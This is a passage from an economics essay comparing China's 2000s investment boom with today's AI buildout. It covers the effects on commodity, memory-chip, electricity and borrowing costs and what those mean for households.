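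According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), countries also have to adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions, and they need electricity and internet connections to use them. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, so many of the children who would benefit most from a cheap AI tutor can't yet use one.

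## Demand for materials, power and capital

A new producer lowers the price of what it sells but can raise the price of what it buys. China needed iron ore, copper and oil to build its factories and cities. AI companies need memory chips, electricity and borrowed money, so households have to pay more for the same things.

### Metals and oil during China's building boom

Between 2002 and 2007 the prices of oil and iron ore nearly tripled, and the price of copper more than quadrupled. China's share of the world's iron ore consumption rose from 22 percent to 44 percent in those years. China also accounted for about 90 percent of the growth in world copper consumption from 2000 to 2006, according to *Riding a Wave*, a 2008 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine.

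These shares don't show how much of the price rise China caused. Jenkins (2011), in *The “China effect” on commodity prices and Latin American export earnings*, estimated how much more of each commodity the world consumed in 2007 than it would have if Chinese demand had grown only as fast as everyone else's. He then divided this extra demand by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which output grows when the price rises by 1 percent:

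rise in price = extra demand / elasticity of supply

For copper, the extra demand was 12.3 percent. Mining companies had invested little in the 1990s, when copper was cheap, so they couldn't expand quickly. Jenkins therefore assumed an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.25, which means China's extra demand made copper 49 to 123 percent more expensive. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

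| | Price rise, 2002–2007 | How much China's extra demand added to the 2007 price | Price rise without that demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | 185% | 96–154% | 12–45% |
| Aluminium | 95% | 46–73% | 13–34% |
| Copper | 357% | 49–123% | 105–206% |
| Oil | 185% | 11–27% | 124–157% |
| Soybeans | 81% | 5–8% | 68–72% |

By these estimates, China caused most of the rise in iron ore and aluminium prices, roughly half of the rise in copper, and much less of the rise in oil. Jenkins describes the figures as orders of magnitude, because doubling an elasticity halves the estimated effect. The iron ore figure is probably too high, since some steelmaking moved to China from countries that then needed less ore. The dollar also lost about a quarter of its value over the period, which raised the dollar price of every commodity.

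Even the small effect on oil could matter to households. Suppose a family spends 4 percent of its budget on petrol, and crude oil makes up half the price of petrol. If Chinese demand makes crude 20 percent more expensive, the family's cost of living rises by 0.4 percent. The lowest estimate of American households' gain from cheaper Chinese goods is about half a percent of income, before subtracting the higher cost of petrol, which would cancel most of that gain.

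Countries that sold raw materials gained. Jenkins calculates that Chinese demand added about $56 billion to Latin America's export earnings in 2007, or 7 percent of its total exports. The mineral exporters Peru, Chile and Bolivia benefited most.

The IMF (2006) reported that some observers thought the world had entered a lasting period of high prices, particularly for metals. But after China's growth began to slow in 2011, metal prices fell by half and energy prices by 70 percent. Columbia Business School argues that the slowdown explains only part of this fall. Mining companies had also had years to open new mines.

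### Chinese saving and interest rates

China invested heavily but saved even more. A country that earns $100, consumes $50 and invests $40 has $10 left to lend abroad. It lends this by exporting more than it imports and accepting bonds and other foreign assets for the difference. China's surplus peaked in 2007 at 0.65 percent of world GDP and fell below 0.1 percent by 2018, according to figures that jzmazlish cites.

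Much of the money went into American bonds. When more investors want a bond, its price rises and its yield, the return to a new buyer, falls. A bond that pays $50 a year yields 5 percent if it costs $1,000 but only 4 percent if it costs $1,250. Mortgage rates tend to follow bond yields, so Chinese saving could make it cheaper for American families to buy houses, at a time when they were also paying less for furnishings because of Chinese factories.

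Some economists argue that this foreign money also inflated the housing boom that collapsed before the 2008 financial crisis. Others put more weight on causes inside the United States. jzmazlish thinks foreign money contributed, but puts more blame on mistakes in regulation and monetary policy, a shortage of housing and irrational expectations. The economist Scott Sumner disputes how much the housing collapse contributed to the recession.

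Economists who worried about these surpluses before the crisis mostly expected a different kind of crisis. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff warned in 2005 that the dollar might move sharply, and Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser wrote in 2004 that the system could break down within three or four years. A crisis came at about that time, but it began with mortgages, and the dollar has risen 14 percent in real terms since 2005. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence that Chinese lending caused the crisis.

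Chinese saving does not determine interest rates by itself either. China's surplus has returned to about its 2007 peak, or above it by some estimates, yet American interest rates rose in 2026.

### Franz's comparison of investment booms

Franz argued in October 2026 that spending on AI rivals China's investment boom. His employer, Capital Group, manages $3.6 trillion, so it has a commercial interest in how investors see AI. By his figures, China's fixed investment, including factories, machinery and housing, rose from roughly $360 billion in 2000 to $3.2 trillion in 2010. He cites a projection that five large American cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) will spend about $800 billion in 2026.

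Both figures are plausible. China's GDP was about $6 trillion in 2010, so $3.2 trillion is a little over half of it, close to the peak of roughly 50 percent that Franz gives. Actual investment may be somewhat lower, because China's most widely quoted investment series includes purchases of land, which add nothing to the stock of buildings and machines.

Other figures for AI investment are similar. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) gives a figure of $720 billion for the companies Franz covers, excluding Oracle.

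But AI investment is still smaller than China's was. The $800 billion is a quarter of what China invested in 2010, even before adjusting for inflation. Franz bases his comparison with China's scale on forecasts that the world will invest $10 trillion to $15 trillion in AI chips, data centres and power over the next decade, which is still less than the inflation-adjusted $20 trillion he gives for China's decade. He also estimates that AI investment is about 2 percent of world GDP, while China's investment in 2010 was nearly 5 percent.

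Even a smaller boom can raise the price of an input if it takes a large share of a supply that can't grow quickly. China consumed 44 percent of the world's iron ore in 2007. AI orders and supply agreements now account for about half of the available capacity for making memory chips, according to the market research firm IDC.

### Memory chips, phones and computers

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all of the world's advanced memory, and they now put AI customers ahead of makers of ordinary computers. In October 2026 a standard laptop memory chip cost $27.50, more than double the price a year earlier. It was the nineteenth month in a row that the price set a record, according to *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026).

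The supply of memory has responded even less to high prices than the supply of copper did. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the memory a device uses while running, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price therefore rose by about 350 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.01, a tenth of Jenkins's lowest figure for copper. Part of the price increase probably reflects a shift towards more expensive AI memory, since the price of the laptop chip rose much less.

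Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 percent in June, and said it had never seen the cost of a component rise so much so quickly. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises IDC's forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. These forecasts imply an average of about $455 in 2025. The average is rising partly because cheap phones are disappearing, so it overstates the increase for any one model. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10 to 30 percent.

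The memory shortage is hurting people who buy cheap phones the most. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell only about 180 million in 2027. Memory now makes up as much as 64 percent of the cost of a low-end phone (Killian 2026, *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*). Relative to their incomes, poorer households probably gained at least as much as richer ones from cheap Chinese goods, but they are losing more from the memory shortage.

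### Electricity

American electricity prices rose 0.9 percent in October 2026, the largest monthly increase in six months. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) links rising electricity use to data centres. But high energy prices were also pushing up inflation that autumn, so AI may account for only part of the increase.

Data centres are likely to need much more power. Franz cites an International Energy Agency projection that they will use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly as much electricity as Japan uses. The agency has since projected 1,000 terawatt-hours, double the current level, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

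A family can delay replacing a phone, but it can't put off using electricity. Its bill also depends on where it lives, because grids can carry only limited amounts of power between regions. In November 2026, voters in 44 places approved restrictions on data centres, according to a count in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such restrictions may hold down local bills, but they could also move the demand elsewhere or slow the growth of AI supply.

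### Borrowing costs

AI investment can raise interest rates in two ways. When it pushes up prices, the Federal Reserve may raise its policy rate. When AI companies borrow heavily, they compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises long-term rates.

The Fed raised its rate in September 2026 and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October. Lichtenberg reports that almost all officials at the October meeting thought further increases would probably be appropriate. Many said the AI buildout was raising the prices of consumer technology, though more mentioned energy.

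Higher interest rates do little to slow AI spending, according to Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management. He said the Fed would have to create "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond to rates to offset that spending. People with mortgages and car loans would then bear much of the burden of controlling inflation that AI companies had helped cause.

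Yields on American government bonds with terms of 2 to 10 years rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the Federal Reserve's September meeting. The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that market commentators attributed part of the rise to AI companies' borrowing, geopolitical events and uncertainty about the Treasury's plan to buy back bonds. The strength of the economy and expectations of a higher Fed rate also explained part of it. If a mortgage rate rose by the same amount, from 6.5 to 6.85 percent, a new 30-year loan of $300,000 would cost about $70 more a month. AI would be responsible for only some of that increase, and people with savings would earn more interest.

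China's saving helped hold down borrowing costs while its factories made goods cheaper. AI companies are pushing borrowing costs up before most of the savings from their products have reached households. AI is quickly getting cheaper, but households buy little of it directly. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, while the timing and size of the productivity gains remained uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

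The building boom also creates income. Slok estimates that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of American economic growth over three quarters, though he says the true share is probably somewhat smaller because companies import many of the chips and other equipment. Memory makers are earning far more, as copper exporters did during China's boom. Households that don't work for these businesses or own shares in them mainly face higher prices.

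### Signs that the expensive phase is ending

IDC expects the memory shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, while some industry sources expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. If memory prices fall while shipments keep growing, chip factories have probably caught up with demand, but if shipments fall too, AI companies have probably stopped building.

A collapse is a real possibility. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. A collapse would make phones and loans cheaper, but it would put people out of work and could delay the cheaper services that AI might provide.

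In September investors were still demanding much higher interest on the debt of large AI spenders than on government debt. If the companies began to pay for new data centres out of revenue, they could keep building while borrowing less, which would ease the upward pressure on other borrowers' interest rates.

Households will be better off only if their savings on services exceed what they lose through higher prices and borrowing costs. A family that spends 2 percent of its budget on phones and computers, and pays 20 percent more for them, loses about 0.4 percent of its purchasing power. If office work accounts for 17 percent of the family's cost of living, directly and indirectly, the cost of that work has to fall by about 2.4 percent to make up the loss, provided firms pass on all of the saving. If they pass on a quarter, the cost has to fall by nearly 10 percent. Higher electricity bills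 and loan payments would increase the required fall in both cases.
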